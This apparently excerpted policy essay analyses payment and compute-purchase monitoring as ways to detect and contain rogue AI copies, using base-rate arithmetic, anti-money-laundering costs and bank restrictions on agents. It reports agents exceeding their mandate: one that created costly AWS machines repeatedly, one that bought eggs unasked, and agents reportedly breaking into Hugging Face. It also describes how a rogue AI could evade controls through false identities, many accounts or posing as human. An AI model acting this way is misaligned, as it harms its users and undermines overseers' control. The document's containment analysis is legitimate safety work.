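Some of the patterns that might reveal a rogue AI's copies also occur in ordinary infrastructure. On Base, 20 wallets relayed nine in ten of the payments, and a single wallet had funded all of them in matching instalments. Bitquery concluded that they were one system that relays other people's payments, although it couldn't work out who ran it. An investigator might take the same pattern for copies of an AI sharing a fund.

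Sudden purchases of computing are perhaps the clearest warning sign of an AI trying to grow, but lawful agents make them too. In May 2026 an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist network whose members mostly use small, cheap servers. The best account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), in which Lan Tian, a network engineer who wasn't the operator, described the episode and published chat logs. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five powerful machines with 48 processors each, as well as other services. It then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly, creating another set of machines each time.

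About a day later, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30. Commenters on online forums estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator reportedly concluded that "next time a better agent is needed."

To a bank, this would have looked much like a rogue AI renting machines to copy itself, or like theft. InfoQ describes how attackers stole the access keys of a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, then ran up a $14,000 bill in a day using Anthropic's Claude models. In both cases, a small customer suddenly owed a cloud company thousands of dollars. The bill alone doesn't show whether the cause was a mistake, a thief or an AI that nobody controls.

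The compute provider can see more, and sooner. AWS logs the creation of a machine within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the customer's billing data. AWS's budget alerts rely on that data, so they can arrive after the money is spent. A spending limit that relies on the same data is just as late. InfoQ instead recommends alerts when expensive machines are created, and account rules that forbid an agent from creating them.

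### Ten thousand mistakes to find eighty

Even an accurate monitor makes mostly mistakes when it looks for something very rare. Suppose there are 10 million agent accounts and 100 of them belong to rogue AIs. A bank's monitor flags 80% of the rogue accounts and only 0.1% of the lawful ones:

correct flags = 100 × 0.80 = 80

false positives = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only one flag in 126 is right. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the test by the strength of the evidence:

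odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

The odds that an account is rogue start at 1 to 99,999. A flag is strong evidence, since the monitor is 800 times as likely to flag a rogue account as a lawful one, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 125.

A second signal from a compute provider multiplies the odds again. Suppose the provider checks the accounts the bank flagged, and its own test flags 80% of the rogue ones and 1% of the lawful ones. If the provider's errors are independent of the bank's, false positives fall from 10,000 to 100. But the two firms may be wrong about the same customers. An agent like the one on DN42 would worry its bank with a sudden bill and its provider with a sudden order for machines. The third row below shows the result if the provider flags 20% of the bank's false positives instead of 1%.

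| When the defender acts | Rogue accounts flagged | Lawful accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank flags the account | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Both flag it, with unrelated mistakes | 64 | 100 | 39% |
| Both flag it, with shared mistakes | 64 | 2,000 | 3% |
| Either flags it, with unrelated mistakes | 96 | 110,000 | 0.09% |

Requiring both signals spares many lawful customers but lets 16 more rogue accounts through. Acting on either signal catches nearly all the rogue accounts but flags more than 1% of everyone else. A sensible compromise is to review an account when one signal appears and freeze it only when both do.

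The provider's test may be worse than assumed here, because a provider often can't see which model a customer is running. US banks have to keep their suspicious activity reports secret, so an investigator may have to combine the bank's evidence with the provider's.

All these figures assume there are 100 rogue accounts. If there are none, the bank's monitor still produces 10,000 flags, all of them wrong. Staff who have closed thousands of false alarms may dismiss the first real one.

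### What the existing rules cost

Banks already have this problem in their anti-money-laundering (AML) work. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 report from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 financial institutions. In 2017 those institutions spent about $2.4 billion on AML and employed more than 14,000 people in it. They reviewed roughly 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the institutions that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports.

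The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without making a follow-up call. Most of the law enforcement staff surveyed by the US Government Accountability Office had used bank reporting. This is compatible with the institute's finding if investigators search the whole database often but any one report rarely matters. In the same study, AML compliance took about 2% of 2018 operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks examined, and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Pol's 2020 paper estimates that compliance worldwide costs more than a hundred times as much as authorities recover from criminals, though his data on this are as uncertain as his data on seizures.

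Dividing the 19 institutions' spending by their number of alerts gives $150 per alert. This overstates the cost of a simple review, because the money also paid for identity checks, software and training. Even at that rate, reviewing all 10,080 flags in the example would cost a bank about $1.5 million. If a new batch arrived every month, the total would be about $18 million a year, which large payment firms could afford.

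The customer may not be worth $150 to the bank. The median seller on Base earned $2.50 in August from the payments Bitquery counted. No bank could recover the cost of reviewing such a customer from fees, so it would be cheaper to close the account without checking whether the alert was right.

Banks have treated people this way for years, a practice known as de-risking. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office surveyed banks along the US border with Mexico, where businesses handle a lot of cash and cross-border payments. It estimated that 80% of the banks had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, and that the same share had turned away high-risk customers or limited their accounts because such customers drew extra scrutiny from regulators. Some of the closed accounts presumably belonged to launderers, but a bank that refuses a whole class of customers doesn't try to tell the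 launderers from the legitimate customers.

### How American banks shut agents out

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America restricted outside AI agents' access to customer accounts, Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) adds in *Scoop* that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking them, and that Wells Fargo was trying to contain the risks.

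In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. Some banks had also seen agents phone call centres, or do things their users didn't seem to have asked for. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell an agent with permission from one that had broken into an account. Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen any rogue agents on its platforms, so it was evidently acting on the general risk.

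Bank of America said it would keep its limits while it worked out who is liable when an agent makes a bad payment, and that a human should approve money leaving an account. It also wanted customers to be able to trace money that an agent had moved. Citi said its policy protected customers' accounts and information.

The banks also have a commercial motive. Albu reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. This would benefit customers at the banks' expense. Someone with $20,000 in an account that pays nothing would gain $800 a year if an agent moved the money to one that paid 4%.

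Citi still lets certain data-sharing services read account information, and Mills found that most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can warn its user that a bill is due or that another bank pays more interest, but the user has to log in and move the money. That is a minor nuisance for someone with one account, but a small business that wants an agent to pay its invoices loses much of the benefit.

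Reuters reports that in November several large and mid-sized banks, which it did not name, set up teams to examine their systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The banks limited how long their own agents could work, kept passwords and records out of the agents' reach, and separated them from critical systems. One source said the incident had made banks slower to adopt the newest models. These restrictions reduce the work that the banks' agents can do for them.

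### Preventing fraud and containing a rogue AI

Most of these restrictions would be worth considering even if no AI ever escaped, because they reduce theft, mistaken payments and disputes over who should cover a loss. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. A refund and a better confirmation screen would address that kind of mistake. Mastercard cites a survey in which 78% of financial institutions expected agent commerce to increase fraud significantly, which gives those institutions enough reason to pay for controls.

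Payment monitoring also prevents fraud, so advocates of a new monitoring rule should count as the cost of containment only the part that fraud prevention wouldn't justify. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year, including the harm to lawful customers. If it prevents $15 million of fraud a year, it pays for itself, and any help against a rogue AI is free. If it prevents only $6 million, its help against rogue AIs has to be worth at least the other $4 million. Advocates also shouldn't count the fraud savings as evidence that the rule contains AI.

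The two purposes also call for different monitors. A fraud monitor looks for payments that will lose somebody money, so it wouldn't flag a rogue AI that sells good software, pays its rent on time and never disputes a charge. October's restrictions stop an agent from entering someone else's account, so they wouldn't affect an AI that had set up a company and opened an account in the company's name either.

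The November controls come closer to containment because a bank's own agent, if it went rogue, would have fewer passwords to steal and less time to use them. The controls work because the bank runs the agent and can decide in advance what it can reach, which no bank can do for an outside AI.

### Narrower rules

A government that wanted payment controls specifically against rogue AI could choose something narrower than monitoring every agent for everything.

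| Rule | Who bears the cost | Would a rogue AI comply? | Protection if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register wallets that agents control | Every lawful owner of an agent | No, or under a false name | A smaller group of accounts to search |
| Cap what each agent can spend | Lawful agents with large budgets | It could, by using many accounts | It has to obtain and run more identities |
| "Know your agent" checks | Developers, sellers and payment firms | Only by posing as a lawful agent or taking one over | Firms that require the checks refuse it |
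| Emergency power to block agents | Nearly nobody until someone uses it, then all lawful agents | No, it would pose as a human | Freezes on accounts already identified |
| Checks on purchases of computing | Cloud customers and compute providers | It might use a false identity or avoid paying | Providers can still watch the machines |

Denton suggests making owners register any wallet that an agent controls. A rogue AI would have no reason to register, but the rule could still help if nearly everyone else did. If 99% of the lawful agents in the earlier example registered, about 100,000 would remain unregistered. A monitor that checked only unregistered agents would then wrongly flag about 100 accounts instead of 10,000. It would still find 80 rogue agents if none had registered, or 40 if half had registered under false names. But the bank would first have to recognise an unregistered agent,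 and a wallet that an AI controls looks the same on the ledger as one that a person controls. Without a way to distinguish them, the monitor would have to check human customers too.

Spending caps are easier to enforce because they apply no matter who the customer is. Mastercard already offers a voluntary version called Agent Pay, which gives an agent a token in place of a card number. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Mastercard Anticipates Surge in AI Agents Driving Digital Commerce*, the token is tied to a particular user, is limited by spending rules that the user sets, and leaves a record of what the user intended. These rules protect users from their own agents, so most users would probably accept them.

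A compulsory cap would be more contentious. At $100 a day, one account could rent machines for three small copies at $32 each, so a rogue AI would need 334 accounts to run a thousand copies. Those would cost roughly $40,000 to $53,000 at the $120 to $160 that North Korean workers pay for a set of false accounts, and each account would be another chance to get caught. But the busy wallet on Base spends nearly $1,800 a day, so its owner would need an exemption, and a rogue AI could apply for one too. A cap on the card also wouldn't have saved the DN42 operator, because AWS bills after supplying the machines, and the operator would still have owed the money when the card declined the charge.

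"Know your agent" checks extend know-your-customer rules to software. They are meant to establish which agent is paying, who it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Mastercard says that Agent Pay recognises and authenticates agents so that banks and merchants can apply their own controls. Visa has launched an Agent Score and an Agent Directory for sellers. A large developer can easily get its agents into such a directory, but a hobbyist may find it hard. If sellers began to refuse unlisted agents, the hobbyist would lose customers through no fault of their own.

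These checks would work best against an agent that had passed them honestly and escaped later, because the payment firm would know whom to call and which token to cancel. But until someone noticed the escape, the agent would still appear legitimate. Mastercard warns that an agent's credentials can be valid even when its actions no longer match what the user wanted. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that an agent can't become a customer in regulated finance on its own, because someone has to open the account, pass the KYC and AML checks and accept liability. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain replace banks, software can already hold a wallet and trade without any of this. Gong expects agents to experiment there first for that reason, and "know your agent" checks would also push agents that fail them towards decentralised finance.

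Denton proposes giving authorities the power to cut agents off from payments in high-risk situations, which would leave lawful agents alone in normal times. Using that power today would cost little, since agents account for a small part of commerce. If the forecasts for 2030 are right, blocking every agent would hold up $8 billion to $14 billion of consumer spending a day, and officials would hesitate much longer before acting. A block would also mostly hit lawful agents, because payment firms could block the agents that had identified themselves, while an AI posing as a human would carry on. A power to freeze particular accounts quickly, with a deadline for court review, would be more useful and do less damage.

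Checking only purchases of computing seems to offer the best tradeoff. An agent that books flights or buys data by the cent would never face these checks. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million agents rent a substantial amount of computing, and that 90 of the 100 rogue accounts are among them. The same bank monitor, used only on this group, would correctly flag 72 rogue accounts and wrongly flag about 100 legitimate ones. That is slightly better than the combined result of the bank and the provider in the earlier example, and adding the provider's own evidence could improve it further.

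Which customers the checks affect depends on the threshold. If the checks began at $1,000 a day, a single very large copy at $2,549 a day would trigger them, but 31 small copies could run on one account without doing so. A threshold low enough to catch one small copy would affect many students and start-ups. An AI running on hijacked machines would avoid these checks and any other rule about payments. The DN42 agent would have crossed the $1,000 threshold, and flagging it would have been a false positive. But if AWS had phoned about the order for machines instead of waiting for the bill, the operator might have saved most of the money.
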